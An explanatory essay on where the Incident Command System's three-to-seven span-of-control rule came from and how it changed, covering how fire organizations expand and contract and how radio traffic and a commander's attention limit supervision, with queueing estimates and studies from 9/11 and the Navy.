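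FIRESCOPE produced the Incident Command System and the Multiagency Coordination System (MACS). MACS helps agencies divide engines, crews and aircraft among several fires, but it has no authority to command anyone. This lack of authority puzzled Army officers, according to *Engineering the Incident Command and Multiagency Coordination Systems* (Stambler and Barbera, 2011), a history based on documents and interviews. Robert Irwin, who managed FIRESCOPE from 1975, recalled that five Army colonels visited the coordination center around 1980 and that each took him aside to ask who was really in charge.

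ICS, the second system, organizes the work at a single fire or other emergency. It replaces the agencies' separate organizations with one that is led by an incident commander or a joint command and has sections for operations, planning, logistics and finance. On a small fire, the incident commander may do all of these jobs alone and appoint other people only as the work grows.

The basic tactical unit in Chase's account is the strike team, a set of similar vehicles or crews under one leader. His example is a team of five engines. The design therefore included the number five by 1980, although the designers may have chosen it for reasons other than span of control, such as how many engines a fire department could spare at once.

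The partners often disagreed. Chase admits that consensus "remained an elusive goal", and that the design was the researchers' best judgment of what would suit everyone. But the span of control does not seem to have been one of the main disputes. FIRESCOPE's *A Record of Significant Decisions* (1981) lists ten years of formal decisions, from accepting the term "strike team" in 1975 to sharing radio frequencies in 1980, and none concerns how many subordinates a supervisor should have.

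The agencies tested ICS before they adopted it. They ran an exercise at San Luis Obispo in late 1974. The Los Angeles city fire department then tried parts of the system and used some of them at a high-rise fire in 1976. In 1978 the Pacoima fire became the first large fire that agencies officially managed with ICS and MACS. The Stanford Research Institute also estimated in 1974 that the recommended system could cut the combined yearly cost of fire protection and fire losses by more than 15 percent.

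All of this was evidence about the system as a whole. An agency that used ICS in 1978 gained a common vocabulary, a single organization and a shared planning procedure along with a limit on span, so its success could not show that five subordinates were better than eight. To test that, the designers would have had to run similar exercises with different spans, as the Army did with its infantry squads in 1956.

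### The rule in 1981

The rule appears in section 3.6 of *Operational System Description* (1981), a manual also known as ICS 120-1. In general, anyone responsible for managing an emergency should have three to seven subordinates, with five as a "rule of thumb". The right number depends on the kind of incident, the task, the hazards, and the distances between the people or units. The manual allows exceptions, such as a crew leader, who will normally supervise more than five people.

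The manual gives only "safety factors as well as sound management planning" as reasons for the number, and cites no study, trial or earlier manual. That is little support for a figure that emergency services across the country later adopted, though the designers did not present it as more precise than a rule of thumb.

The manual is more specific about the danger of growth. In the first hours of a large fire, engines and crews keep arriving, and they all initially report to the same person. He can end up with too many subordinates just when he most needs to think ahead, so the manual advises supervisors to expect this and prepare for it. This is a good reason to appoint more supervisors early. It could also explain why the norm is below the maximum, since a supervisor with five subordinates can take on two more without exceeding it. But the same argument would support a norm of six and a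 maximum of eight, so it doesn't explain the specific numbers.

In the manual's examples, five is closer to a limit than a norm. In one example, an operations chief, who directs all the firefighting, has five units reporting to him when two more strike teams arrive. Seven would still be within the range, but he puts the units under two new supervisors. A chart of a full-sized operations section allows up to five branches and 25 divisions or groups, or five per branch.

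The 1956 infantry experiment also produced a figure of five, but it doesn't confirm the manual's figure because it tested a different kind of supervisor. The soldiers had no leaders between them and the man in charge, so his job was most like that of a crew leader, the one supervisor the manual names as an exception. An operations chief directs strike teams and crews that already have leaders of their own. That job is more like a company or battalion commander's, and the Army never ran a comparable experiment on how many units such a commander could direct.

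A crew leader may reasonably have more people because a crew usually works close together on one job and is not under fire. If so, the span depends heavily on how far apart subordinates are and how much their tasks differ, as the manual notes.

### Tracing the number back

The 1981 manual bases the structure of ICS on "a large fire organization" that federal fire agencies had developed over time. FIRESCOPE's official timeline, *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*, confirms that many agencies were using this Large Fire Organization as their model in 1974.

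However, this evidence concerns the structure, and the number may have come from somewhere else. In EMSI's description of the Large Fire Organization, a Fire Boss supervised a Plans Chief and a Line Boss, who ran the firefighting. That span of two is below the minimum ICS later set. EMSI does not mention any general limit on span in the older system.

The Forest Service had been working on fire organization for decades before FIRESCOPE, and had measured how people worked at fires. Matthews (1940), in *Crew size affects fire fighting efficiency*, reported on time studies of firefighting in the Douglas fir forests of the Northwest. But knowing how efficiently a crew of a given size works doesn't tell us how many crews one supervisor can direct.

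In 1953 the service had a text called *Principles of Organization for Forest Fire Suppression*. Wildfire Today's *Highlights from the 1977 CDF Fire Control Handbook* reproduces a chart from it for a fire divided into two sectors. The *Fire Task Force Report* (1957) included proposals to standardize the fire control organization, train crew bosses better, and research operations. If the three-to-seven range is older than FIRESCOPE, the 1953 text is a likely place to find it, but none of the accounts of ICS's origins quotes a span of control from that text.

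No specific evidence traces the three-to-seven rule to the military, although people often suggest it came from there. EMSI reports that veterans returning from the Second World War drew on their experience of command when they built the Large Fire Organization, but it also says the result had "no direct linkage" to military command. It identifies one specific thing the veterans brought home, the T-shaped cards that French artillery units had used to keep track of their guns. American fire agencies used similar cards to keep track of engines and crews.

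The structure of the Army these veterans had served in also makes the military explanation less convincing. Most of its infantry commanders directed three or four main units, because the Army had organized each level from the company to the division around three such units. Veterans who copied that structure would probably have settled on three or four, so if the rule did come from them, someone later widened the range.

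Management textbooks are a more likely source. EMSI says FIRESCOPE's members had backgrounds in business management, systems engineering and public administration as well as firefighting and military service. They considered span of control along with other management ideas, some of which they absorbed without noticing. By the 1970s, a small span had been standard advice for decades. Sir Ian Hamilton's range was three to six, and Urwick's limit was five or at most six. A range of three to seven centered on five would have seemed unremarkable to anyone who had taken a management course.

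This is still only a resemblance. EMSI warns that no single model or experience can explain the design, and ICS leaves out half of Hamilton's rule, that spans should narrow toward the top of an organization. Even a documented link to Hamilton would add little support for the number, because he didn't base his figures on trials either.

The designers also had a practical reason to choose one simple range. Irwin told Stambler and Barbera that the system had to work for "a dumpster fire, a high-rise fire, a flood" or a major chemical spill. Firefighters from different agencies had to remember the rule and apply it the same way without much thought. Separate numbers for each kind of emergency might have fitted the work better, but they would have been harder to teach.

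The reason for choosing three, five and seven, if anyone wrote it down, may be in the contractors' unpublished reports. One of these, by the Mission Research Corporation, described the field command system in 1974, shortly before FIRESCOPE renamed it the Incident Command System. The Forest Service kept a copy at its Riverside laboratory.

### From southern California to the whole country

ICS spread first among agencies that fight wildfires. In 1981 the National Wildfire Coordinating Group, which brings federal and state agencies together, accepted a recommendation to develop it for national use. The Forest Service planned to use it everywhere by 1985.

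After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the federal government wanted one system for every kind of emergency. A presidential directive led to the National Incident Management System (NIMS), which the government issued in 2004 and updated in 2008. NIMS made ICS the standard not only for fire departments but also for police, hospitals, public works departments and many others. FIRESCOPE's designers had intended ICS for all kinds of emergencies almost from the start, but they had developed and tested it mainly at fires.

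The rule became stricter as it spread. FEMA's *National Incident Management System Refresh Review Package* (2016), a draft of the next edition, kept the range of three to seven but called five "optimal" rather than a rule of thumb. It told supervisors to appoint others under them as necessary "to maintain this ratio". The passage still listed hazards, tasks and distances as influences on the span but no longer mentioned crew leaders as an exception. It cited no new evidence for the stricter wording.

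### The 2017 revision

The final edition, which FEMA released in October 2017, dropped the range of three to seven from the rule. It kept one supervisor to five subordinates as the optimum but made this ratio a guideline. Supervisors were to use their own judgment, because "effective incident management frequently necessitates ratios significantly different from this".

The change therefore came after April 2016, when FEMA opened the draft to public comment. FEMA received 2,862 comments over the next month. FEMA's *Refreshed National Incident Management System Release* (2017) gives the number reviewed as more than 3,000 and describes the new edition as a product of the commenters' "collective expertise". Some commenters probably objected to the old range, but FEMA's announcement does not explain this change.

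EMSI's *Summary of Changes to 2017 NIMS* says FEMA loosened the guidance to provide more flexibility, and that the span is now "up to common sense", which describes the effect of the change more than its cause. Another possible reason, based on the same summary, is that the guidance had to cover more kinds of work. In the 2008 edition, span of control was one of fourteen principles for ICS alone. The 2017 edition applied those principles to all the command and coordination structures in NIMS, including emergency operations centers, where officials away from the scene find supplies and support the people in the field. Supervising twelve people at desks in one room is easier than supervising twelve crews around a fire.

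The final wording fits this explanation because it refers to operations centers as well as incidents. But the 2016 draft already applied the principles to these centers and still kept the range of three to seven. The wider scope therefore cannot be the whole explanation, unless people who worked in the centers read the draft and complained that the range did not suit them.

The new text also does not specify whether the different ratios are usually wider or narrower than 1:5, how much they differ from it, or how often supervisors need them. FEMA was probably acknowledging what experienced supervisors already did. But if supervisors frequently need very different ratios, it is unclear in what sense five is the optimum for incident management in general. Five might be the best number for an ordinary fire, or just a convenient starting point.

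### What trainees still learn

Both versions of the rule are in circulation in 2026. FEMA's *Lesson 3*, part of an introductory NIMS course, follows the 2017 edition and calls the 1:5 ratio "only a guideline". FIRESCOPE still publishes ICS manuals, and its *Managing Large Scale Incidents* (2020) states that FIRESCOPE's ICS documents are designed to comply with NIMS. A California fire department could still teach three to seven and comply with NIMS, because NIMS leaves the ratio to the judgment of the people at the incident.

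Other FEMA courses have kept the old range. *ICS Feature* teaches that a supervisor should have between three and seven subordinates, and ideally no more than five. This differs slightly even from the 2016 draft, which treated five as the optimum, so that three subordinates would be fewer than ideal. Under the wording in *ICS Feature*, three is just as good as five. *NIMS Management* combines both editions on one page. Its text uses the looser wording of 2017, but the picture beside it shows one supervisor with three subordinates and another with seven, and labels these as the limits.

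A student who remembers the picture will learn the older rule. This may do little harm to a new supervisor, who has no experience to judge by and can at least use a fixed range as a warning to ask for help. An experienced supervisor could be worse off if he added a level of command to a simple job just to get back under seven subordinates.

Among these course pages, only FEMA's *ICS Principle* offers evidence for the range. It says "Experience has shown" that three to seven people is effective. With fewer than three, operations are generally inefficient, and more than seven is generally too many for one person. Fire agencies have used ICS since the 1970s, so this extensive experience deserves some weight. Someone would probably have noticed if nine or ten subordinates had worked well at most fires, or if five had regularly overwhelmed supervisors.

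Supervisors who follow the three-to-seven rule add another supervisor before they reach eight subordinates, so they seldom find out how well they would have managed eight. When a supervisor does have ten or twelve, often a fire has grown faster than help could arrive, and the operation might have gone badly with any span. Experience with the rule can therefore show that three to seven is workable, but it is much weaker evidence that eight is too many.

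## How an incident organization grows to keep spans small

A supervisor who wants to stay within three to seven subordinates has to add leaders while the fire is still growing. Under the standard ICS procedure, the first officer to arrive, often the captain of a fire engine, becomes the incident commander and handles every function himself, directing the crews, making the plan, ordering supplies and tracking costs. He gives a function its own leader only when he can no longer manage it along with the others. A supervisor who is about to have too many people reporting to him adds a level of command below himself. In principle, positions on the chart stay empty until they are needed.

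### From four engines to sixty

Suppose four engines reach a brush fire. Each engine and its crew count as a single resource, as would a bulldozer or helicopter with its operators, or a hand crew. The commander directs the four captains himself, so he has a span of four and needs no leaders between himself and them.

When the fire spreads and sixteen more engines arrive, the commander cannot direct all twenty captains, so he groups the engines into strike teams, each under a leader who usually has his own vehicle. With five engines per team, as in Chase's example, he has four teams. *Operational System Description*, the 1981 manual, recommends strike teams partly because a supervisor can plan more easily when he knows how many engines a team has and what they can do.

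The commander can form a task force for a job that needs a mix of resources, such as an engine, a hand crew and a bulldozer. The task force also has one leader, but it is temporary, and its members leave the fire as single resources.

Engines without an assignment wait in a staging area, ready to leave within three minutes, and a staging area manager checks them in. The crews also need food and fuel, so the commander appoints a logistics chief. In the manual's example of a growing fire, logistics is the first of the four sections to get a chief, and the commander continues to direct the firefighting. Six people now report to the commander: four strike team leaders, the staging area manager and the logistics chief.

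At sixty engines there are twelve strike team leaders, which is too many for one person to supervise. The commander appoints an operations chief to take over the firefighting, who puts the teams into three ICS divisions of four teams each. An ICS division covers an area, and its supervisor directs all the teams working there. The manual advises drawing the boundaries along natural breaks in the terrain and vegetation. An ICS group is at the same level but has a task, such as protecting houses, instead of an area. A group can work across several divisions, so its supervisor has to coordinate with the division supervisors.

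In *The Ten Command-ments of Intelligent & Safe Fireground Operations*, Emery (2007), a battalion chief in Washington state, finds these definitions weak because every crew does some task in some place. Emery prefers to say that a division supervisor has teams with several objectives and a group supervisor has teams with only one. By that distinction, a group is probably easier to supervise than a division with the same number of teams, although Emery sets a limit of five for both.

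In this example, three division supervisors and the staging area manager report to the operations chief. If there are enough aircraft to need an air operations director, the director also reports to him, which brings his span to five.

A larger fire may need branches, an optional level between the operations chief and the divisions or groups. In the manual's example, an operations chief has four divisions and one group and is about to get two more divisions and another group. Eight would be too many, so he forms two branches of four. Branches can also keep each agency's people together. After an airliner crashes in a city, the police, firefighters and medical teams might each have a branch, even if nobody has too many subordinates.

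With a span of five at every level, five branches contain 25 divisions, 125 strike teams and 625 engines. Emery does the same calculation for teams of two or three firefighters and gets a total of up to 1,875 people at work.

| Engines | Who directs the firefighting | His direct reports | Leaders between the commander and an engine's captain | Leaders from strike team level up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
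| 4 | Commander | 4 engine captains | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | Commander | 4 strike team leaders, 2 others | 1 | 5 |
| 60 | Operations chief | 3 division supervisors, 2 others | 3 | 17 |
| 625 | Operations chief | 5 branch directors, 2 others | 4 | 157 |

The last column includes the commander but leaves out everyone in planning, logistics, finance, staging and air operations. The operations chief has five branches and two other direct reports, for a span of seven, the top of the 1981 range. Every other leader in the firefighting line already has five subordinates, so the organization has little room to take on more engines.

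### The commander's seven reports

In a full organization, seven people report to the commander: four section chiefs and three command staff officers. According to the U.S. Forest Service's *Incident Command System (ICS)*, the planning chief's people track resources, map the fire and prepare the action plan. The finance chief's people record working hours and handle contracts and claims. On the command staff, the information officer deals with the press and the public, the liaison officer deals with other agencies, and the safety officer looks for hazards.

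Emery does not count the command staff, which would give this commander a span of four. The same choice arises over whether to count a general's staff heads. The command staff officers do take up some of the commander's time. For example, he has to authorize what the information officer releases. The safety officer can stop an unsafe act without asking him first, which saves time but means a crew may have to obey someone outside its own chain of command.

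The section chiefs can add levels too. A full logistics section has six units: supply, facilities, ground support, communications, food and medical. On a very large fire, the manual lets the chief group them into two branches of three, which cuts the chief's span from six to two.

Fire officers disagree about which section chief to appoint first. Fire Engineering's *Expanding ICS with a Planning Perspective* proposes that the second command officer to arrive become planning chief instead of operations chief. The commander would keep directing the firefighting himself and get help with planning, and perhaps logistics, until he had a specific need for more.

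A planning chief works much like a general's staff. He reduces the work each crew makes for the commander, but all the crews still report to the commander, who now has one more subordinate. An operations chief takes over the crews but adds a level between them and the commander. Appointing a planning chief first therefore makes sense if the commander has four or five units and a complicated fire. If he already has twelve strike teams, he needs an operations chief to take them over.

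Emery also doubts that most fires need an operations chief. He thinks many firefighters may never meet one in their careers, and he seriously considers appointing one only when he has two branches. At a fire in a single building, he builds the organization from the bottom up, starting with divisions, but he would start from the top for a disaster that covers a region.

### Adding leaders early

The rapid build-up that the 1981 manual warns about is hard to manage partly because engines are often easier to find than qualified supervisors. Suppose a commander has four engines, five more arrive every twenty minutes, and the first officer who could supervise a division is an hour away. If the engines come singly, the commander has nine captains to direct after twenty minutes, fourteen after forty, and nineteen after an hour. If each group of five comes as a strike team with its own leader, the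 commander has five, six and then seven people to direct.

Strike teams therefore give the commander more time, but only if the agencies form them before the engines reach the fire. Otherwise he has to choose leaders from the captains already at the fire, and each captain he chooses has to leave his engine to someone else.

A staging area also helps keep spans small. Emery points out that its manager can look after a hundred teams because he only records their arrivals, departures and destinations, and does not direct their work. A commander who sends new engines to staging adds one direct report, however many engines come, and can call them forward as he finds supervisors for them. The drawback is that the engines are not fighting the fire while they wait.

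Emery's main advice is to appoint supervisors before the span becomes a problem. He gives the example of a rapid intervention team, which stands by to rescue firefighters who get into trouble. A commander would normally give this job to a three-person engine crew. Emery would immediately make the crew's officer a group supervisor, with the other two firefighters as the team. If a rescue becomes necessary, the commander can send more teams to a supervisor who is already in place, without changing the commander's own span.

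Emery would start with a branch for a long technical rescue, such as one from a collapsed trench. A commander who starts with a group may have to promote its supervisor and appoint new group supervisors under him in the middle of the rescue. Emery thinks a branch that turns out to be unnecessary does no harm.

FEMA teaches that a supervisor with too many subordinates can also redistribute them instead of appointing more leaders. If one division has seven strike teams and its neighbor has three, moving two teams gives each supervisor five. This works as long as the teams can move without leaving part of the fire uncovered.

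### Splitting a fire

The 1981 manual describes a typical division on a large wildfire as three strike teams of hand crews, one of bulldozers and one of engines, with at least 131 people in all. (An army division has roughly a hundred times as many.) Twenty-five such divisions have more than 3,200 people on each shift. If the fire needs more than that, the commander can extend the organization in several ways.

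The incident commander can add a second operations section, with one chief for the east of the fire and one for the west. In the manual, both sections report to a deputy commander so that they work together. The commander still has seven direct reports, since the deputy takes the place of the single operations chief. If one base can no longer supply all the camps, the commander can add a second logistics section in the same way.

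The manual does not recommend a second planning section, perhaps because two sets of planners could easily contradict each other. Instead, it recommends that the planning section set the general objectives and give each branch its own goals, a weather report and a list of available resources. The branches then work out the details. This leaves the people at the top with less to decide but does not change the spans.

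These measures cost less than a complete second organization, and the manual recommends them if only one section is struggling. It recommends splitting the fire into two incidents if a barrier such as a ridge divides it, if it is separating naturally, or if two or more sections need a lot of reinforcement. The existing leaders set up an area command, decide where to divide the fire, and choose a commander and staff for each side. They then arrange separate facilities and set a time for the two incidents to begin under their own names.

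After the split, each incident commander may still have seven people reporting to him, so his span may be no smaller. But he has a smaller area to oversee and one plan that fits it. The area commander has two incident commanders reporting to him, plus whatever staff he needs.

FIRESCOPE's 2020 manual also recommends area command when several incidents in the same region compete for the same crews. Without it, the incident commanders have to negotiate with each other or go through the agency's dispatch center. An area commander sets priorities and can move scarce crews from one fire to another. The incident commanders may disagree, but they have to adjust their tactics to what they are given. An area commander has the authority to command them, unlike a coordination group under MACS.

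An area commander can also take over some of the dispatch center's work. In a heavy rainstorm, many people may report the same flooded streets, and a dispatcher who treats each call as a new incident may send crews to the same place twice. An area commander who knows where his crews are can ask the nearest one to check.

Area command takes time to set up, and FIRESCOPE advises agencies to rehearse it and to write down the area commander's authority in advance. It also advises against stationing the area commander with one of the incident commanders, since people could confuse the two jobs.

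### Shrinking again

As the fire dies down, the organization has to release leaders as well as engines. Suppose 45 of the 60 engines go home, leaving three strike teams. If all three division supervisors stay, each supervises a single strike team that already has a leader, the arrangement Foster objected to. The operations chief should therefore release the division supervisors and direct the three strike teams himself. Later, the commander can take back operations and release the operations chief.

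Some of the planning work increases as the firefighting winds down. The planning section's demobilization unit decides how people and equipment will leave and makes sure everyone gets the instructions. The 1981 manual advises starting this work early in the fire, particularly the lists of who is there, because some crews will have arrived without giving all their details. City and county crews often need no special instructions because they are close to home. An area commander can send a crew straight to another fire instead of releasing it.

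### What Bigley and Roberts found

The manuals describe how the organization should change, but in *The Incident Command System* (*Academy of Management Journal*, 2001), the organizational researchers Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts studied how it changes in practice. They interviewed and observed members of one large fire department to try to explain how an organization with so many rules and ranks could adapt quickly to a fire.

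They identified four ways it did so. First, officers built the structure at the scene, adding roles as they learned what the fire required. People also switched roles. A captain might supervise a division until a more senior officer arrived, then go back to leading his own crew. Authority could move to whoever knew most about a problem, such as a specialist in hazardous chemicals, even though the formal chain of command stayed the same. Finally, if the plan was failing, the commander could pull everyone back and build a new organization around a different plan.

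Bigley and Roberts thought this worked partly because the roles were standard. A firefighter who takes over a division already knows the supervisor's duties and reporting line, so nobody has to negotiate them. The department also let people improvise within limits, and officers worked to keep a shared understanding of the fire, which they passed on when they changed positions.

This is good evidence that trained people can add and drop roles during an emergency. But it comes from one department, whose members trained together and knew the system well, and it may not apply to a disaster involving agencies that have never worked together. The researchers also did not compare this department with others that used wider spans or a different system. Their findings help explain how a department can keep spans small as a fire grows, but they are not evidence that five subordinates are better than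 eight.

Fire chief Kristopher Blume recounts in FireRescue1's *Are you a command coach or a command thief?* that leaders sometimes fill the positions on the chart by reflex, which takes people away from the work. Suppose four engines bring twelve firefighters to a fire. If the commander appoints all four section chiefs and all three command staff officers from among them, only five people, including the commander, are left to fight it.

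This seems to contradict Emery's view that an unneeded branch does no harm, though much depends on where the supervisor comes from. A chief who arrives alone can run a branch without taking anyone off a hose, but an engine officer who becomes a supervisor leaves his crew a third smaller. That loss may matter a great deal in the first ten minutes and very little an hour later, when other crews are waiting in staging.

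### What expansion costs

Each new supervisor has to learn what the crews are doing, and the crews have to learn whom they now report to. In the example above, an engine that arrived at the start reports first to the commander, then to a strike team leader. Its strike team reports first to the commander, then to a division supervisor. If anyone misses one of these changes, a crew may wait for orders from the wrong person or get orders from two people.

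Handing over command is riskier. Blume writes that the handover should include a clear announcement of who is in charge, the strategy, the state of the resources and the main dangers. He warns that if commanders often change without this, crews come to expect instability. Some senior officers give orders directly to crews while someone else is still in command. Even when the orders are sound, the commander can no longer coordinate the work or be sure where everyone is.

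The extra levels also slow communication. With sixty engines, the commander's order passes through the operations chief, a division supervisor and a strike team leader before it reaches an engine captain, and a captain's warning passes back through the same three people. They can act on many warnings themselves, which saves time, but the commander still hears late about anything that affects the whole fire.

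Qualified supervisors are also scarce. When a fire grows from twenty engines to sixty, the number of leaders in the firefighting line more than triples, from 5 to 17. A fire that burns through the night needs a second set of leaders, or 34 for two shifts, and the section chiefs and their staffs need relief as well. The 1981 manual also calls for deputies to be as qualified as the chiefs they assist. An agency that cannot find enough good supervisors has to choose between giving experienced ones more subordinates and putting inexperienced ones in charge of a few. The three-to-seven rule favors the second option.

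Appointing leaders achieves little if the commander does not use them. Emery judges a person's real position by whom he talks to, not by his vest or radio name. A commander who still gives orders to individual engine crews is doing a strike team leader's job. If sixty captains can call him and expect an answer, his workload has hardly changed, even if his chart shows an operations chief and three divisions.

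## How radio and attention set a ceiling

If sixty captains can call the commander, most who try will find him talking to someone else. The same can happen when only seven people report to him. How long they wait depends on how many there are, how often they call and how long each exchange takes. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a rough estimate of the wait.

Treat the commander as a shop with one cashier. He has *n* subordinates, each of whom needs an exchange with him every *T* seconds on average. An exchange takes an average of *s* seconds, including the time he spends thinking about his answer. The share of his time that these exchanges fill is

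ρ = *ns* / *T*

The simplest queueing model, known as M/M/1, assumes that calls come at random moments, that their length varies at random, and that he takes them in order. The average time for a subordinate to be heard and answered is then

*s* / (1 − ρ)

The table assumes, for illustration, that each exchange lasts 40 seconds and that each subordinate calls every 300 or 150 seconds. The last two columns use a different model, in which a subordinate who is waiting makes no new calls and *T* is the time from the end of one exchange to the subordinate's next call.

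| Subordinates | M/M/1, *T* = 300 | M/M/1, *T* = 150 | No new calls while waiting, *T* = 300 | No new calls while waiting, *T* = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67 s | 200 s | 50 s | 60 s |
| 4 | 86 s | Overload | 57 s | 74 s |
| 5 | 120 s | Overload | 66 s | 93 s |
| 7 | 600 s | Overload | 88 s | 145 s |

In the first model, going from five subordinates to seven multiplies the delay by five. Calls tend to come in clumps, and a commander with seven subordinates is busy 93 percent of the time, so he has few idle moments to catch up. An eighth subordinate would bring more work than he has time for, and the backlog of calls would keep growing. If the situation changes twice as fast, a fourth subordinate is enough to overload him.

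Delays in the second model are much shorter, but each added subordinate still lengthens them by more than the last. Real callers probably fall between the two models. A captain who cannot get through may solve the problem himself, but the longer he waits, the more he has to report about the fire.

Both models also assume that calls arrive at a steady average rate. *Empirical Modeling of Public Safety Voice Traffic*, by Taher, Bacchus and colleagues, used detailed measurements of public safety radio channels to show that the lengths of calls and of the gaps between them varied significantly over time. The formula is therefore better at showing how delays grow than at predicting any particular delay. It also cannot justify the three-to-seven rule, because the limit depends on how long each exchange lasts. If exchanges took 20 seconds instead of 40, the same commander could take calls from fourteen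 subordinates before a fifteenth overloaded him.

### The channel and the commander

The model merges two limits, the radio channel, on which only one person can speak at a time, and the commander's attention. The IAFC, an association of fire chiefs, distinguishes between them, warning of both "radio-channel overload" and "cognitive overload" in the people listening. It adds that constant chatter can lead people at a fire, including the commander, to tune out the radio.

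Suppose each 40-second exchange includes 16 seconds of radio talk, and the commander spends the other 24 checking his map and deciding. Seven subordinates then take up 37 percent of the channel's time and 93 percent of the commander's. A second channel would halve the load on each channel but leave him just as busy.

The channel reaches its limit before the commander does when many people use it for talk the commander doesn't need. If twenty crews on the same channel each spend eight seconds every five minutes talking to one another, its load rises from 37 to 91 percent. Moving the crews to their own channel would then help a great deal.

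Parness (1975), in *Digital Communications in Police Operations*, analyzed 2,729 Los Angeles police messages and used a voice-operated switch to measure how much of the time each channel was in use. Each dispatcher handled the cars of one police division, but three or four dispatchers shared a transmitter and had to wait for it to be free before speaking. At ten o'clock on a Friday night, one shared transmitter was busy 91 percent of the time, while the channel that cars in one of its divisions used to call in was busy only 29 percent.

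Parness calculated the resulting delays rather than measuring them. The average delay was about two message lengths when the channel was busy 60 percent of the time, and six or more at 90 percent. The M/M/1 queueing model, which assumes that message lengths vary widely, would give ten at 90 percent. Delays are shorter when messages are all about the same length, and many police messages were standard phrases.

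Between 15 and 40 cars used each channel, which was possible because most radio calls were short. In one hour in one division, seventeen acknowledgments took less than 23 seconds in total, about as long as a single request to check whether a person was wanted. A dispatcher sends officers to an incident but does not supervise what they do there, so forty cars on a channel do not amount to a span of control of forty.

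### How much traffic an emergency brings

The most detailed measurements of radio traffic in a large emergency come from the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001. Federal investigators used recordings of four police and fire channels to calculate how much of the time someone was transmitting. *The Emergency Response Operations* (Lawson 2005) reports that traffic rose to about five times its normal level after the first aircraft struck, then stayed at about three times normal. If calls tripled in the M/M/1 example, the commander could handle at most two subordinates instead of seven.

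The surge came mainly from people calling more often. An interim report, Lawson (2004), in *Fire Service Technologies and Guidelines*, gives the average transmission length on three of the channels before and after the first impact. On two of them it fell slightly, from 3.8 seconds to 3.3 on one and 3.1 on the other. On the third, a police channel, it rose from 1.9 seconds to 3.4.

Investigators also rated how well a trained listener could understand each channel, from 1 for unreadable to 5 for perfect. Between 33 and 45 percent of the traffic was rated 1 or 2, partly because people talked over each other. At 8:49 a.m., three minutes after the first impact, the Port Authority police desk told officers to stay off the air, and at 10:10 a city police dispatcher told units that three of them were talking at once. But steel and concrete also weakened the signals, and some microphones had stuck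 open, so the ratings do not show how much of the problem came from overload. A message lost for any reason often leads to another call to repeat it.

The recordings also give little evidence of how busy the fire commanders were. The fire department's communications truck was out of service that day, and nobody recorded the department's other radio traffic at the scene.

Radio traffic can grow nearly as much without a disaster. The NTIA, which manages the federal government's radio frequencies, measured mobile radio use around an Olympic Games to estimate how an emergency might affect it. In some bands, use just before and during the Games was up to three or four times as high as afterward.

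At an ordinary fire, the commander may do most of the talking. FireRescue1 counted 23 radio transmissions, one every 2.6 seconds, in one minute of a house fire where children might have been trapped. That left little spare time on the channel. The commander made 14 of the transmissions: four statements, four orders and six requests for information. This is only one tense minute of one fire, but it shows that a commander can crowd the channel by asking for reports.

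### Listening to several people at once

The US Navy limits each operator in a ship's command center to two active voice circuits and assigns critical circuits to at least two people in case one misses a message. According to StrategyPage (2013), a military news site, Western tank commanders have commonly followed up to five radio nets (groups of radios on the same channel) since the Second World War. One of the five is the tank's intercom, and others link the commander to his unit and his superior. The two figures conflict less if most of a tank commander's nets are silent most of the time.

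The Navy's figure comes from *Word Spotting in a Multichannel Virtual Auditory Display* (Brock, Wasylyshyn and McClimens, 2016), which also reports a small experiment at the Naval Research Laboratory. Five volunteers from the laboratory each memorized eight code words, then listened through headphones to four simulated Navy circuits for seven or eight minutes. When they heard a code word, they had to click on the circuit it came from. A computer played the messages one at a time, so no two voices overlapped.

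The volunteers could hear every message clearly, but they caught only 49 percent of the code words at normal speed and 20 percent when the computer doubled the speed. Separating the voices therefore did not remove the limit on attention. Trained operators would probably do better, since these volunteers had little time to learn the words and were also following a map of ships and aircraft. The exact percentages are not reliable with so few people, and scores were slightly higher when speech was sped up by 65 percent than by 50 percent.

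In the laboratory's earlier experiments with news and stories, listeners understood up to four speakers played one at a time at increased speed better than two speakers talking at once at normal speed. They understood speech that was 65 percent faster about as well as normal speech. In *Minimizing Information Overload in a Communications System Utilizing Temporal Scaling and Serialization*, McClimens, Brock and Mintz (2006) describe the Navy's idea of having a computer hold incoming messages and play them faster, one after another. This would create a real queue like the one in the model, with a shorter *s*. An urgent message could have to wait behind a routine one, so they also want software that turns speech into text, judges its priority and interrupts when necessary.

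Equipment can also make voices easier to tell apart. *Increasing Voice Communication Channels Using Man's Binaural Listening Capability* describes an experiment in which people wearing earphones understood simultaneous messages much better over two channels than over one. Later Navy research, which McClimens and colleagues summarize, found that operators performed better when voices seemed to come from different directions, but still did significantly worse when several people spoke at once.

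### Which remedy relieves which limit

The common remedies for overload work on different limits, and some relieve one at the expense of the other.

| Remedy | Effect on the channel | Effect on the commander's attention | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate nets | Large relief | Spares him other people's talk | People overhear less |
| A supervisor for several crews | Relief if they talk face to face | Large relief | Adds a level of command |
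| Reporting by exception | Relief | Relief | Silence can mean trouble |
| Aides who monitor radios | None | Relief | Takes people, who may filter badly |
| Text | Large relief | Some relief | Someone has to read it |
| Shared map | Fewer position reports | Some relief | Needs a working data link |

ICS relies heavily on separate radio nets. *Operational System Description* calls for a command net, one or more tactical nets for the crews, a support net for supplies and changes in engine status, and separate nets for aircraft. In the plan Chase describes, crews keep their own agency's frequencies, while supervisors from division level upward share a command net and a logistics net. He recommended twelve pairs of channels for these shared nets across southern California, so that radio traffic from several large fires would not interfere. British fire services apply the same principle to whole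 incidents. NFCC's *Effective management of radio communication* describes giving each incident its own talkgroup, a set of radios that receive only one another's transmissions.

A radio net can be busy even when the incident commander's span of control is small. The ICS command net links the commander to seven direct reports and to every division and group supervisor, so with 25 divisions, more than thirty people share it.

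Splitting people among radio nets reduces the traffic on each one, but it can also give the commander more work. Fire Engineering's *Improving Fireground Radio Communications* gives the example of a supervisor who asks the commander for a ladder. A truck crew on the same net hears the request and replies that the ladder is on its way. If the crew were on another net, the commander would have to relay the request.

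Adding a supervisor can ease the limits set by both radio and attention. Fire Engineering's *Fireground Communications and the NIOSH 5* describes a commander who puts three engine crews into a "fire attack" group under the first crew's officer. The commander now calls one person instead of three, and that officer will probably talk to the other two crews face to face rather than by radio.

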